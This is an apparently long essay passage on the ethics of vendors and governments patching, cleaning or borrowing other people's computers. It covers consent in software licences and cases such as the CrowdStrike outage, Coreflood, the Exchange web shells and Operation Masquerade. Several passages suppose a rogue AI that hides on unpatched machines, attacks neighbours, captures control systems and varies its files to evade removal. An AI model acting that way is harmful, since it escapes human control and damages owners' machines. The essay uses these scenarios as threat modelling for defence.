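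Corporate terms are more explicit. CrowdStrike's store terms describe remote tools that can be used for "executing scripts and executables, deleting files, terminating processes", and a feature that lets the company install other companies' software on customers' machines. A business that accepts these terms should expect CrowdStrike's product to delete a hostile program. "Executing scripts and executables" would also cover almost any use of the processor, but the phrase describes what a protective tool is able to do, so it is hard to read it as an offer by the customer to protect strangers.

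Vendors can also change the terms later. SentinelOne, another maker of endpoint security agents, reserves the right to amend its *Master Subscription Agreement* "in its sole discretion", and customers accept the changes by continuing to use the product. In 2001, the internet provider Juno used new terms to claim the right to run computations on its subscribers' machines. On the evidential account, continued use shows very little unless customers noticed the change.

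Users also have to accept all of the terms or none of them. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that social media terms mostly treat users' choice as implicit and bundled, and that users can reverse it only by leaving the platform. Operating systems are harder to leave than social networks. If Ruth could refuse to lend her processor at night only by giving up Windows or its patches, keeping both wouldn't show that she was happy to lend it.

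### Whether people read the terms

The wording of a software licence is poor evidence of what users meant to permit, because almost nobody reads it before accepting. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The software company PC Pitstop once hid an offer of money in its licence, and four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000 prize, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*.

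Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested what people would accept without noticing by inviting 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. When signing up, 74% of the students skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take about 16 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, with a median of 14 seconds. The terms allowed users' data to be shared with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. The study found that 93% of participants agreed to the terms and 98% missed these clauses.

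The two researchers repeated the experiment with 500 adults aged 50 and over. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022) reports that 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 91.4% accepted a privacy policy that let NameDrop switch on the camera or microphone of any device used to reach the service, without further notice. Of the clauses in these experiments, the one on cameras and microphones is closest to the powers a software vendor has. The older adults had been told that they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they may have taken less care than they would with a real service. However, people setting up a new laptop are often in a hurry and may take little care either.

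Clearer terms help a little. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent saw the app's privacy policy in one of six designs, had to scroll to the end, and then took a six-question quiz. With plain text, 17.4% passed by answering at least five questions correctly. The most successful design followed the policy with illustrated slides summarising the main terms, and 41.7% of the parents who saw it passed on the first attempt.

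In three of the designs, parents could consent whatever their quiz score. Of those who failed, 97.3% consented, compared with 96.9% of those who passed. It was therefore impossible to tell from a click on "agree" whether a parent had understood.

A vendor could take some comfort from these figures. If parents who understood the terms also agreed to them, ignorance probably wasn't why the others agreed. This matters on Dougherty's view, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), that consent is invalid if someone gave it because the other party failed to disclose what it had a duty to disclose. Dougherty developed the view mainly for medicine but meant it to apply elsewhere. For example, a surgeon who doesn't mention that removing a prostate causes sterility cannot rely on the consent of a patient who would have refused had he known. If the patient would have agreed anyway,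 the surgeon may still have been negligent, but the consent isn't invalid for this reason.

By that test, it doesn't matter that Ruth didn't read about patches, because she would almost certainly have agreed to them. Night-time borrowing is a much more surprising term than anything in a typical privacy policy. In the first NameDrop study, people who declined the terms of service had spent 90 seconds longer on them than people who accepted, which suggests that surprising terms put people off when they notice them. A vendor that puts such a term in a licence knows that almost nobody will see it. If the vendor asked Ruth on a separate screen instead, her answer would be far better evidence of what she wanted.

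### What owners would say if asked

Vendors might rely instead on presumed consent, meaning what owners would say if asked. Doctors do this when an unconscious patient needs emergency surgery. They operate because nearly everyone would want them to and the patient can't answer. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and the same is true of hypothetical consent, so the patient hasn't agreed to anything. Doctors should go by what the patient would say only while they can't ask, and if the operation can wait until the patient wakes up, they should wait.

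Nearly all owners want security holes closed, which gives vendors a good reason to patch machines whose owners have never expressed a view, such as users who didn't notice that updates were on. Some of these owners would be hard to reach, because a router has no screen and its maker may have no address for the buyer.

The argument for presuming consent is much weaker when the vendor wants to borrow Ruth's processor. A vendor that can start a program on her laptop can easily display a question there too, and she has several weeks of borrowing in which to answer it. The FBI did more than that in 2011, when it obtained written consent from owners before removing the Coreflood malware from their machines. A vendor has little reason not to ask if it is confident that owners would say yes, and if it avoids asking because many might refuse, it already has evidence against presuming their consent.

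Presuming consent also ignores differences between owners. If 80% of a million owners would lend their processors to protect hospitals, a vendor that presumes they all consent overrides the 200,000 who would refuse, even though it could have found out who they were.

The vendor's best reply is that people ignore prompts. If it asks a million owners and only 100,000 answer, it loses the help of many who would gladly have agreed. That is a real loss, but the owners who didn't answer still haven't agreed. Under Dougherty's principle, a vendor's interpretation of consent must be supported both by the evidence it already has and by the evidence it would get by asking. So even if Ruth would say yes, her consent doesn't cover borrowing her processor until the vendor has some evidence that she would. If hostile code spreads faster than people answer messages, the case for presuming consent becomes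 somewhat stronger, at least for measures that nearly every owner would want on their own machine.

### Who can agree for a managed or shared device

If Ruth's employer owns the laptop, her click may permit nothing. Manson describes a woman who tells someone they can borrow a thing she owns jointly, unaware that the other owner has already sold it. Her words are clear, but she no longer has the power to give permission.

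An administrator who accepts CrowdStrike's general terms for a company guarantees that they have "full authority to bind the customer". Manson distinguishes the consent of private owners, who can agree for any reason, from the permission of officials who approve new buildings and have to apply planning rules. An administrator's position is closer to the official's. Authority to buy protection for the company's machines covers patching them and deleting malware. Lending their processors to protect other organisations gives away company resources, so it probably needs approval from someone entitled to do that.

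According to Manson, people can normally release others only from duties owed to themselves, though parents can also agree on behalf of their young children. An employer can therefore let a vendor run software on its laptop, but it cannot give up an employee's claims over the private photographs stored there. A policy against keeping private files at work would weaken those claims without making the employer the owner of the photographs.

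Some employers also extend their security software to employees' own machines. CrowdStrike's terms for one such product require users to state that they own the system or have a right to use it, and to authorise access so that CrowdStrike can provide services "to you and your Employer". CrowdStrike is at least asking the right person, but an employee who needs the software to keep working from home may not feel free to refuse. Dougherty's view of informed consent also rules out consent that the other party obtains by illegitimate pressure.

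Families have a simpler version of the problem. Norton's *License and Services Agreement* makes the subscriber responsible for telling others about the terms and making sure they comply, so one parent may agree for a tablet that the whole household uses. This seems reasonable for patches, which benefit everyone who uses the tablet and cause them little trouble. It is less reasonable if the vendor wants to upload files for research, because some may belong to a teenager or a grandparent who has never heard of the agreement.

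### Kaspersky and UltraAV

A vendor may also pass its access on to another company. In June 2024 the US government banned the Russian security company Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States and, after September 29, from sending updates to American customers. Kaspersky arranged to move about a million of them to UltraAV, an antivirus product from the American company Pango. On September 19, Windows users began to receive an update that replaced Kaspersky's software with UltraAV. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the move earlier that month, but many said they hadn't expected a new program to install itself, and some took it for malware.

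Kaspersky said it wanted to avoid a gap in its customers' protection. They had paid for antivirus protection and were about to lose it, so the company replaced one antivirus program with another. That was much closer to what they had agreed to than using their processors for other purposes would have been.

But people give consent to a particular person as well as for a particular action. In Manson's example, a woman who permits one person to enter her home doesn't thereby permit somebody else to enter. A contract may allow a company to transfer its rights, which can settle the legal question but not whether the customer has meaningfully agreed. Which company it is matters a great deal for security software, because customers are choosing whom to trust with deep control of their machines. Someone who had researched Kaspersky and decided to trust it hadn't made that decision about Pango.

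Presumed consent doesn't justify the switch either, because Kaspersky could have asked its customers. It had ten days left before the ban on updates, and its program could have shown every customer the question. Mac and phone users had to install UltraAV themselves, so leaving the choice to customers was practical. Windows turns on its built-in antivirus when no other is running, so customers who ignored the question would normally still have had some protection.

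Consent is harder to judge after a company merger. Gen Digital now owns Avast and AVG as well as Norton, so people who chose one of those products years ago may now be dealing with a different company. Most customers know that businesses change hands, and the software keeps doing the same job, so their consent plausibly still holds after the sale. The case for consent would be much weaker if a vendor lent its access to a government agency or an AI company that wanted to use customers' processors to fight a rogue AI, because customers would have accepted neither that organisation nor that purpose.

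## Hardening: closing security holes on other people's machines

Most patches go to machines whose owners accepted updates in advance, as Ruth did when she set up her laptop. The case for letting vendors install them without asking again has four premises:

- The vendor sold the software with the flaw in it and should repair it.
- The owner agreed to repairs.
- A patch leaves the owner free to use the machine as before.
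- An unpatched machine endangers other people.

The vendor's permission comes from the owner's agreement. The other premises explain why a sensible owner would agree, and why refusing can be unreasonable. Each is open to a serious objection.

### The vendor's duty to repair

Drivers expect a carmaker that discovers faulty brakes to fix them for free, and people who buy software can reasonably expect the same of a vendor that discovers a security hole. But a duty to repair the software doesn't give the vendor a right to enter a customer's machine without permission, just as an electrician who wired a house badly may not enter it without permission to fix the wiring.

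A vendor that chooses to build open-source code into a product and sell it is responsible for the flaws in that code. Vendors might object that they didn't write it, since commercial products contain a great deal of code that other people publish for anyone to use, often without being paid. The comparison with the electrician is harder to answer. Being responsible for a flaw obliges the vendor to write a fix and offer it promptly and free of charge, but the vendor needs a separate source of permission to install it.

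The duty is stronger because owners usually can't make the repair themselves. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier (2026) points out that vendors control when security patches appear. He imagines AI agents that would find and patch flaws on the customer's side, but notes that software licences would have to change first.

### Updates that carry more than repairs

Ruth agreed to updates that keep her device secure, but vendors sometimes use the same channel for changes that owners would refuse. In 2016 Microsoft distributed Windows 10 to users of older versions as a "recommended" update. A travel agent in California, who said she had never authorised the upgrade, won $10,000 in small claims court after it left her work computer barely usable. HP has sent its printers updates that made them reject other companies' ink cartridges.

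Sony's April 2010 update for the PlayStation 3 is a harder case. It removed the owner's ability to install another operating system, such as Linux, which Sony said was for security. Owners who declined the update kept Linux but lost access to Sony's online network. A hacker had recently used the Linux feature to attack the console's defences, so removing it was a kind of hardening. But those defences existed largely to protect Sony from customers running copied games, and someone who agrees to have a device protected from attackers hasn't agreed to that.

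The usual reply, that these cases count against the extra changes and not against patches, is correct but incomplete. On Dougherty's evidential account, the words on Ruth's setup screen support repairing her Wi-Fi software but not installing a new operating system. But owners often can't get the patches without the extra changes, and some who have had a bad experience turn updates off altogether. They then miss the patches too, which leaves everyone else a little less safe.

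The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from updates that change what a product does, where technically feasible. Its main rules apply from December 11, 2027, to most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device. Where automatic security updates suit a product, the manufacturer must turn them on by default and give users a "clear and easy-to-use" way to opt out. It must also tell users about available updates and let them postpone installation.

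These rules fit what most owners would want and allow for those who disagree. When users never noticed that updates were on, vendors can't rely on consent to justify the updates, but they can rely on the law. The rules do little for old devices, however, because products on the market before December 2027 are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

### Updates that break machines

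CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 is the best-known evidence that protective updates can make machines unusable. The update contained detection rules rather than a patch, but a bad patch can do the same damage in a similar way.

CrowdStrike published its analysis of the cause that August. Months earlier, it had introduced a new kind of rule with 21 fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Nobody noticed, because the first rules of this kind accepted anything in the last field. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did check that field. The program tried to read a twenty-first value past the end of the list, and because it was running inside the kernel, the error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's software for checking new rules had missed the problem because it was also written to expect 21 values.

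Many of the 8.5 million crashed machines were in places that could not easily do without them. In *JAMA Network Open*, Tully and colleagues (2025) reported finding disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined.

Defenders of automatic updates can answer that the problem was how CrowdStrike released this one. Its customers could delay new versions of the program, but the rules files went to all of them at once. Releasing the file to a small group first would probably have shown the fault within minutes, after far fewer machines had crashed. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages and now lets customers decide when to receive them.

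Hospitals can have good reasons to refuse even a sound, carefully released patch. The manufacturer of a scanner may have tested it with only one exact version of its software, and a restart that delays Ruth by two minutes could interrupt a patient's treatment. The vendor, unlike the hospital, doesn't know what the machine is doing at that moment. Schneier says large organisations test updates before installing them because an update might break something.

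Delaying a patch is dangerous too. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, according to the UK's National Audit Office, although Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier. A hospital that postpones a patch therefore ought to protect the machine in some other way, such as keeping it off any network that outsiders can reach. If it does, the vendor has no good reason to override the delay. Similarly, the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act says that the rule on automatic updates doesn't apply to industrial and other critical equipment.

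### The danger to other people

A rogue AI could use an unpatched laptop to hide its tracks or attack the machines around it, so other people are at risk as well as the owner. But their safety may justify too much. If protecting strangers were enough to justify changing Ruth's laptop against her wishes, it would seem to justify borrowing her processor as well. The risk from any one machine is also small, since attackers never use most flaws. Research by the security company VulnCheck found that just 1% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities had been exploited (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

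A person can accept the argument for patching machines without accepting it for borrowing them. People have a duty to stop their belongings from endangering others, which is why drivers must keep their brakes working, but they have no similar duty to lend their cars to the ambulance service. Quong's means principle makes an exception for people who have a duty to bear a harm, and computer owners plausibly have a duty to bear the inconvenience of a restart.

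The low risk per machine understates the danger, because a vendor decides for all its users at once and a worm needs only one flaw that millions of machines share. But owners can also meet their duty by disconnecting an old computer from the internet, which deals with most of the danger as well as any patch could. The danger to others therefore supports telling owners to patch or disconnect, but it gives the vendor much less reason to force a patch on a machine that its owner has already isolated.

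### How AI changed the pace in 2026

Until recently, security flaws in software were hard to find. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws (Anthropic, 2026). The partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google and CrowdStrike, which can send fixes straight to customers' machines. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations were joining the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

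*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

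Repairs have been much slower in open-source projects, which Anthropic scans itself. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed that 94.2% were real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 possible flaws, including many that no outside firm had checked, to the projects' maintainers. The maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight. Some had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

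Critics doubt that the findings are as valuable as the totals suggest. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 entries marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 1,654 marked duplicates. It also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and were still assessing nine. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to check its data.

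Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticisms with the dashboard and concluded that only some of them hold up. In particular, the public figures leave out any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch unannounced. Those patches matter most for vendor access because they go to a very large number of machines. But by either count, AI is finding flaws in open-source software much faster than volunteers can fix them.

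AI also writes patches. Within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, its users had patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the fact that these companies were repairing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers. In open-source projects, a developer still has to decide whether each submitted fix is valid and whether it breaks something else. Górny (2026) describes this work in *The next circle of security hell* and worries that some of the people rushing to patch flaws are making things worse.

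Ruth's consent to patches doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote them, but she can expect the vendor to have tested them. If a company skipped the tests and sent out patches as fast as a model could produce them, it would be relying on consent she gave in the belief that patches would be tested.

Patches aren't being installed fast enough to keep up with attackers. Once a patch or a discussion of a flaw is public, attackers can work backwards from it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, so keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready protects people less than it used to. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). *Exploited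 Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for patching flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The two figures come from different data, so they don't give an exact gap, but they show that attacks often begin weeks before patches are installed.

Anthropic advises developers to shorten their patch cycles and to be "more persistent" with users who run software with known flaws. Persistence can mean reminding users, which respects their decision, or overriding it. Faster patching is also risky, because a vendor that skips the staged release to beat an attacker may repeat CrowdStrike's mistake. Schneier hopes that AI could test each patch in a simulated copy of the customer's systems. That would let vendors move faster without testing patches on their customers, though nobody yet knows how reliable the simulated tests would be.

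### Breaking into old devices to patch them

Faster patching doesn't help a router whose manufacturer stopped issuing updates years ago. Madhavapeddy proposes inoculating such devices by breaking into them before attackers do. In *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat*, written on the day Anthropic launched Glasswing, Madhavapeddy (2026) argued that with Mythos, AI could suddenly chain flaws across devices by itself, and that the internet might need inoculation networks far sooner than expected.

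*Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes how an "antibotty" (from "antibody" and "botnet", a network of captured machines) might work. Ordinary devices would scan their local networks for signs of malware on their neighbours. A device that found some could cut the neighbour off from the network, or exploit the neighbour's flaw before a criminal botnet did and use that access to patch it. If no patch existed, nearby devices could filter the neighbour's traffic or, in extreme cases, stop connecting to it. Madhavapeddy and colleagues expect local devices to reach a vulnerable neighbour before a botnet does, because each has only a few others to check, whereas a botnet has to search large parts of the internet.

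When one person's device patches another's, both owners' consent matters. Suppose a visitor's phone joins a friend's home Wi-Fi and patches the friend's old thermostat. The phone was used on someone else's behalf, so it matters whether the visitor agreed to lend it. The friend shared the Wi-Fi password so that the visitor could get online, which is poor evidence of permission to break into the thermostat.

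In the proposal's favor, the thermostat's owner would very likely want the hole closed, and the patch wouldn't use the thermostat in Quong's sense. But one device has very little information about another. Madhavapeddy and colleagues concede that a device couldn't easily tell a pacemaker from a hallway light bulb, and they call the idea a thought experiment for this reason.

The paper suggests a hierarchy of controllers to coordinate the devices and limit what each may do. That would reduce accidents, but anyone who captured the controllers would gain a way into every home on the network, and a rogue AI would have a strong incentive to try. An attacker could also learn how to exploit new threats from the messages that devices exchange about them. Sealing the messages, as the paper suggests, works only while every trusted device stays trustworthy.

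The law is a more immediate obstacle. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised police work but not well-meaning strangers. Even a maintainer who knows how to repair a flaw would risk prosecution by breaking into users' devices to do it.

### The older dispute over good worms

Computer scientists have argued about helpful self-spreading programs since the 1980s. Vesselin Bontchev collected the objections in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994). Once such a program is released, its author can't reliably control it, and any mistake in it spreads too. The author can't test it on every kind of machine it will meet. It uses owners' memory and processing time, and security software has trouble telling it from a hostile program. It also alters people's data without permission, and somebody could turn it into a weapon with small changes.

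Bontchev didn't completely reject beneficial self-replicating programs. The paper sets out conditions that such a program would have to meet and sketches a way of using replication that might satisfy them. Requiring the owner's permission would remove most of the ethical objections, but it would also make good worms much less appealing, since people propose them mainly to reach machines whose owners don't respond.

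The Welchia worm showed in August 2003 what could happen without such conditions. It appeared a week after Blaster, a hostile worm that was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer, and its author had set it to remove itself the following year. But its search for new machines generated so much traffic that it overwhelmed networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks, and in September it put the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants out of action for several hours.

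Welchia failed partly because it was badly engineered, and a gentler program might do better. In 2015 the security company Symantec described Linux.Wifatch, which had infected tens of thousands of routers and similar devices. It removed other malware, closed a common entry point for attackers and left a message advising owners to change their passwords. Symantec saw no sign that anyone had used it for harm. But its anonymous developers could still send the devices new commands, and owners had only the developers' word that the program would stay harmless.

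### Operation Masquerade

In April 2026 the FBI changed settings on privately owned routers without asking their owners. It had a court's approval and released nothing that spread by itself. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* describes the operation, called Masquerade. Since at least 2024, a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had been breaking into TP-Link routers in homes and small offices. The unit changed the routers' settings for the Domain Name System, or DNS, which computers use to look up the numerical address behind a website's name. For selected targets, the GRU's servers gave false addresses that led to imitations of real services, where the unit collected passwords and emails.

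The FBI sent the routers commands that collected evidence about the GRU's activity, restored the DNS settings supplied by each owner's internet provider, and blocked the route the GRU had used to get in. Restoring the settings was cleaning in a slightly extended sense, because it removed a setting the intruders had left behind rather than a program. Blocking the route was hardening. Both were necessary, since a router with only its settings restored could have been hijacked again the next day. The FBI's 2021 operation on Microsoft Exchange servers had deleted the intruders' code without patching the flaw.

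Collecting the evidence is harder to classify because it helped the investigation more than it helped the owner. This part of the operation used the router partly for other people's benefit, though the use was small. The Justice Department says the commands did not collect the content of legitimate users' communications.

According to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*, the FBI entered the routers by the same remote access method as the GRU. This is roughly what Madhavapeddy proposes for neighbouring devices, but the FBI had safeguards that would be hard for an antibotty network to match. With help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it had extensively tested the commands on the affected TP-Link hardware and firmware, the software built into the routers. It acted on routers that intruders had already compromised, so it didn't have to guess which devices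 might be at risk. It was also a named agency, answerable to a court for what happened.

The Justice Department says that the operation didn't affect the routers' normal functions, and that owners can reverse the changes by logging in to the router or pressing its reset button. This partly answers the objection about control, but it helps owners less if they don't know that anything changed. A factory reset could also bring back the weakness unless the owner installs newer firmware. iTnews reports that owners had no prior knowledge of the operation. The FBI said it was working with internet providers to notify them, which is better than not telling them, but they had no chance to refuse beforehand.

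It is unclear how many routers the FBI patched. iTnews writes that it was thousands, but the Justice Department gives no US figure and says only that the GRU had used routers in more than 23 states. The communications company Lumen counted over 18,000 affected routers worldwide by December 2025. Most were unpatched or no longer supported. The Justice Department advised owners to replace the unsupported ones, since blocking one way into a router does not fix flaws found later.

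## Cleaning: deleting hostile code from other people's machines

An intruder has no right to keep a program on someone else's computer, and the owner never wanted it there, so deleting it takes nothing the owner values. On this argument, cleaning should be easier to justify than patching, which changes software that the owner chose and still uses. Deleting a spy program should leave the machine as it was before the break-in.

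The argument is about the code, but a defender also has to enter the machine to reach it. If a burglar drops a crowbar in someone's kitchen, nobody has a reason to want it there, but a passer-by still may not climb through the window to remove it. Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich (2011), in *Building an Active Computer Security Ethics Community*, ask whether good outcomes can justify researchers remotely controlling machines they don't own, or whether nobody should ever do it. Vendors are in a better position than the passer-by because their customers have given them access, often for this purpose. Their difficulty is knowing whether the code is an intruder's and removing it without harming anything else.

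### Cleaning without asking

Three botnet researchers, Dittrich, Leder and Werner (2010), set out both sides of the dispute in *A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets*, a paper for a January 2010 workshop on research ethics. They deliberately gave no verdict. One of their cases was Storm, a criminal botnet. A team at the University of Bonn had worked out how Storm's operators sent commands to infected machines, and in December 2008 the team presented a way to clean those machines through the same channel. The team had not tested its cleaning program on every version of Windows, and someone could have completed the partial code it published and used it for other purposes.

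In favour of cleaning, Dittrich and colleagues point out that the harm grows the longer a machine stays infected. Many owners don't know about the infection or can't deal with it, and would welcome help. Doing nothing also harms people. The Conficker worm, their other case, reached critical medical equipment in American hospitals and more than 800 computers in hospitals in Sheffield, England. In Houston it closed the municipal courts for a day, and the police temporarily stopped making arrests for some minor offences. Leder, Werner and Martini argue in *Proactive Botnet Countermeasures* that responding to incidents after they happen is often not enough.

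Dittrich and colleagues note that cleaning never reaches every infected machine, that no "good worm" had ever been completely good, and that an uncoordinated clean-up might crash a system that cares for patients. They also counter that virus scanners have crashed computers too and still do mostly good. But people who install a virus scanner have accepted that risk, unlike people whose machines are cleaned by a stranger.

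Defenders can hardly ask a million owners for permission to clean their machines. Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, accept that informed consent may be impracticable at that scale. They also warn that an action can affect millions of devices within seconds, so any harm is often immediate. Someone who cleans a whole botnet at once may not be able to spot a problem and stop partway, as doctors usually can in a drug trial.

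### What cleaning can damage

The owner loses nothing when a vendor removes hostile code, but the vendor can mistake legitimate code for hostile code. In April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent out a faulty rules file that caused its software to identify an essential Windows XP file as a virus. Computers that removed that file lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. Quarantine keeps the suspect file in case of a mistake, but this doesn't help much when the machine can't start without it.

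Removing malware can also do damage even when it has been correctly identified. Some malware writes itself into the owner's own files, and Microsoft warns users of its Malicious Software Removal Tool that "some data loss is possible" and that the tool may be unable to restore some files. The removal program can also be flawed. Sony once put hidden copy-protection software on music CDs, and its tool for removing that software opened a serious security hole. Adam Shostack, who recalls the case in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Warrants for Cleaning Malware in Kelihos*, also asks who decides which deletions are well-intentioned. Somebody might want to delete duplicate files to save owners disk space, or to delete blasphemous files.

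Deleting malware can also destroy evidence. Dittrich and colleagues compare an infected machine to an active crime scene, where a researcher might alter or destroy evidence or get in the way of the police. The owner may need the evidence too. If a criminal has emptied the owner's bank account, for example, the owner might have to show the bank that the laptop had spyware on it. A careful defender therefore copies the malware before deleting it.

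Removing hostile code threatens privacy because the defender has to find the code first. Dittrich and colleagues suggest that some victims would give up privacy to have someone watch over their computers, and compare this to police checkpoints for drunk drivers. But they add that victims never agreed to let researchers analyse their stolen private details. How much a defender needs to see depends on the malware. If it sits in a known place or obeys a known command, the defender can remove it while looking at almost nothing else. A rogue AI that arranged its files differently on every machine would be harder to find, and a vendor might have to read through documents, running programs and message logs to be sure it was gone.

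### Coreflood: consent for deletion but not for stopping

The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed and stole their bank passwords. Over nearly a decade it infected more than two million computers, and each copy regularly contacted the criminals' servers for instructions. In April 2011 the FBI seized five of those servers and replaced them with a substitute server. A federal court allowed the substitute to answer infected machines in the United States with a command that made Coreflood stop running (U.S. Department of Justice, *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*). The FBI did not need the owners' consent. The command deleted nothing, and Coreflood started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending it.

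Even this worried the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which called it "an extremely sketchy action to take", according to Krebs on Security (2011), a security news site. The Justice Department promised to give the owners it could identify instructions for opting out "if for some reason they want to keep Coreflood running". Probably few owners would want that, but the offer treated the decision as theirs.

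The FBI could also have made Coreflood uninstall itself. Neumiller (2011) told the court in *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* that the FBI had successfully tested the uninstall command and that it left users' files alone. The FBI used the command only for victims who signed a form authorising the deletion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), the FBI needed no court order for these machines, because written consent "obviates the need for such authorization". The FBI therefore relied on the court's authority only for a step that a restart would undo, and got the owners' consent before making a lasting change.

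By June the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to machines belonging to 24 victims, or roughly 800 for each signature, and none of the victims reported any harm (FBI court filing, described in Krebs on Security, 2011). The FBI could find these victims because they were organisations that public records linked to their internet addresses. It could not contact home users directly, since their addresses belong to internet providers and often change (iTnews, *FBI details difficulties defanging Coreflood botnet*). Providers had to pass on the warning, and users had to remove Coreflood themselves.

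Contacts from infected American computers fell by nearly 90% in ten days. But contacts from infected computers overseas, where the FBI sent no stop commands, also fell by more than 75%. Most of the decline therefore probably came from seizing the servers, which kept Coreflood from updating itself and let antivirus companies catch up. The FBI had also notified more victims in the United States than abroad, so the stop commands may not explain even the difference between the two declines. The commands did help immediately, though. A hospital network that found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers could investigate calmly because the program had already stopped stealing data.

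Requiring consent left Coreflood on some machines. When the FBI asked in June to switch off its server, it told the court that the malware would start running again on those machines. The criminals could no longer easily collect what it recorded, because the government held the domain names. A rogue AI might not need an outside server, in which case stopping it only until the next restart would be far less useful.

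### Exchange: deletion without asking

In early 2021 a hacking group that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state broke into companies' email servers through flaws in Microsoft Exchange. It left web shells, small scripts that let an outsider run commands on a server through a web address. Microsoft released patches on March 2, and thousands of owners removed the shells, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. In April the FBI got a warrant and deleted one group's remaining shells without asking the owners. The law firm Alston & Bird's analysis, *U.S. Takes Unprecedented Action to Disrupt State-Sponsored Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange*, called removal without the owner's knowledge a novel approach for the FBI.

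*Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (Lowery and McIntyre, 2021) asked the court to release the warrant papers, which explain how the FBI deleted the shells. The FBI entered each shell with the hackers' password, copied it as evidence, and then sent a command through it to delete that one file. It had tested the command on its own server and briefed an outside expert. The warrant did not allow it to copy anything other than the shells. These steps deal fairly well with the worries about misidentification, damage and evidence, although the copy went to the investigators, not the owner.

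The FBI gave two reasons for not telling owners first. It thought most of them were unlikely to remove the shells, which were hard to find, and that the hackers might change the shells if word got out. The infected machines were email servers, which makes the fear of a leak more convincing, because an intruder could have read an FBI email asking for permission. Phone calls would have avoided this, but it would have taken time to reach hundreds of owners and persuade them that the caller was from the FBI.

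The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021) states that the FBI did not patch the flaws or look for other malware that the hackers might have installed through the shells. Deleting only one known file made accidents unlikely, but it left servers open to another break-in and removed the clearest sign of the first. Owners therefore needed to hear about the operation quickly, and the FBI tried to reach them afterwards by email or through their internet providers.

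### PlugX: a decision for each state

PlugX is a spying program that Chinese state-backed hackers have used for years. In 2020 a group known as Mustang Panda released a version that copied itself to USB flash drives and from there to other computers. The group later abandoned the internet address that this version contacted for instructions. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7. Over the next six months, computers at more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries contacted it.

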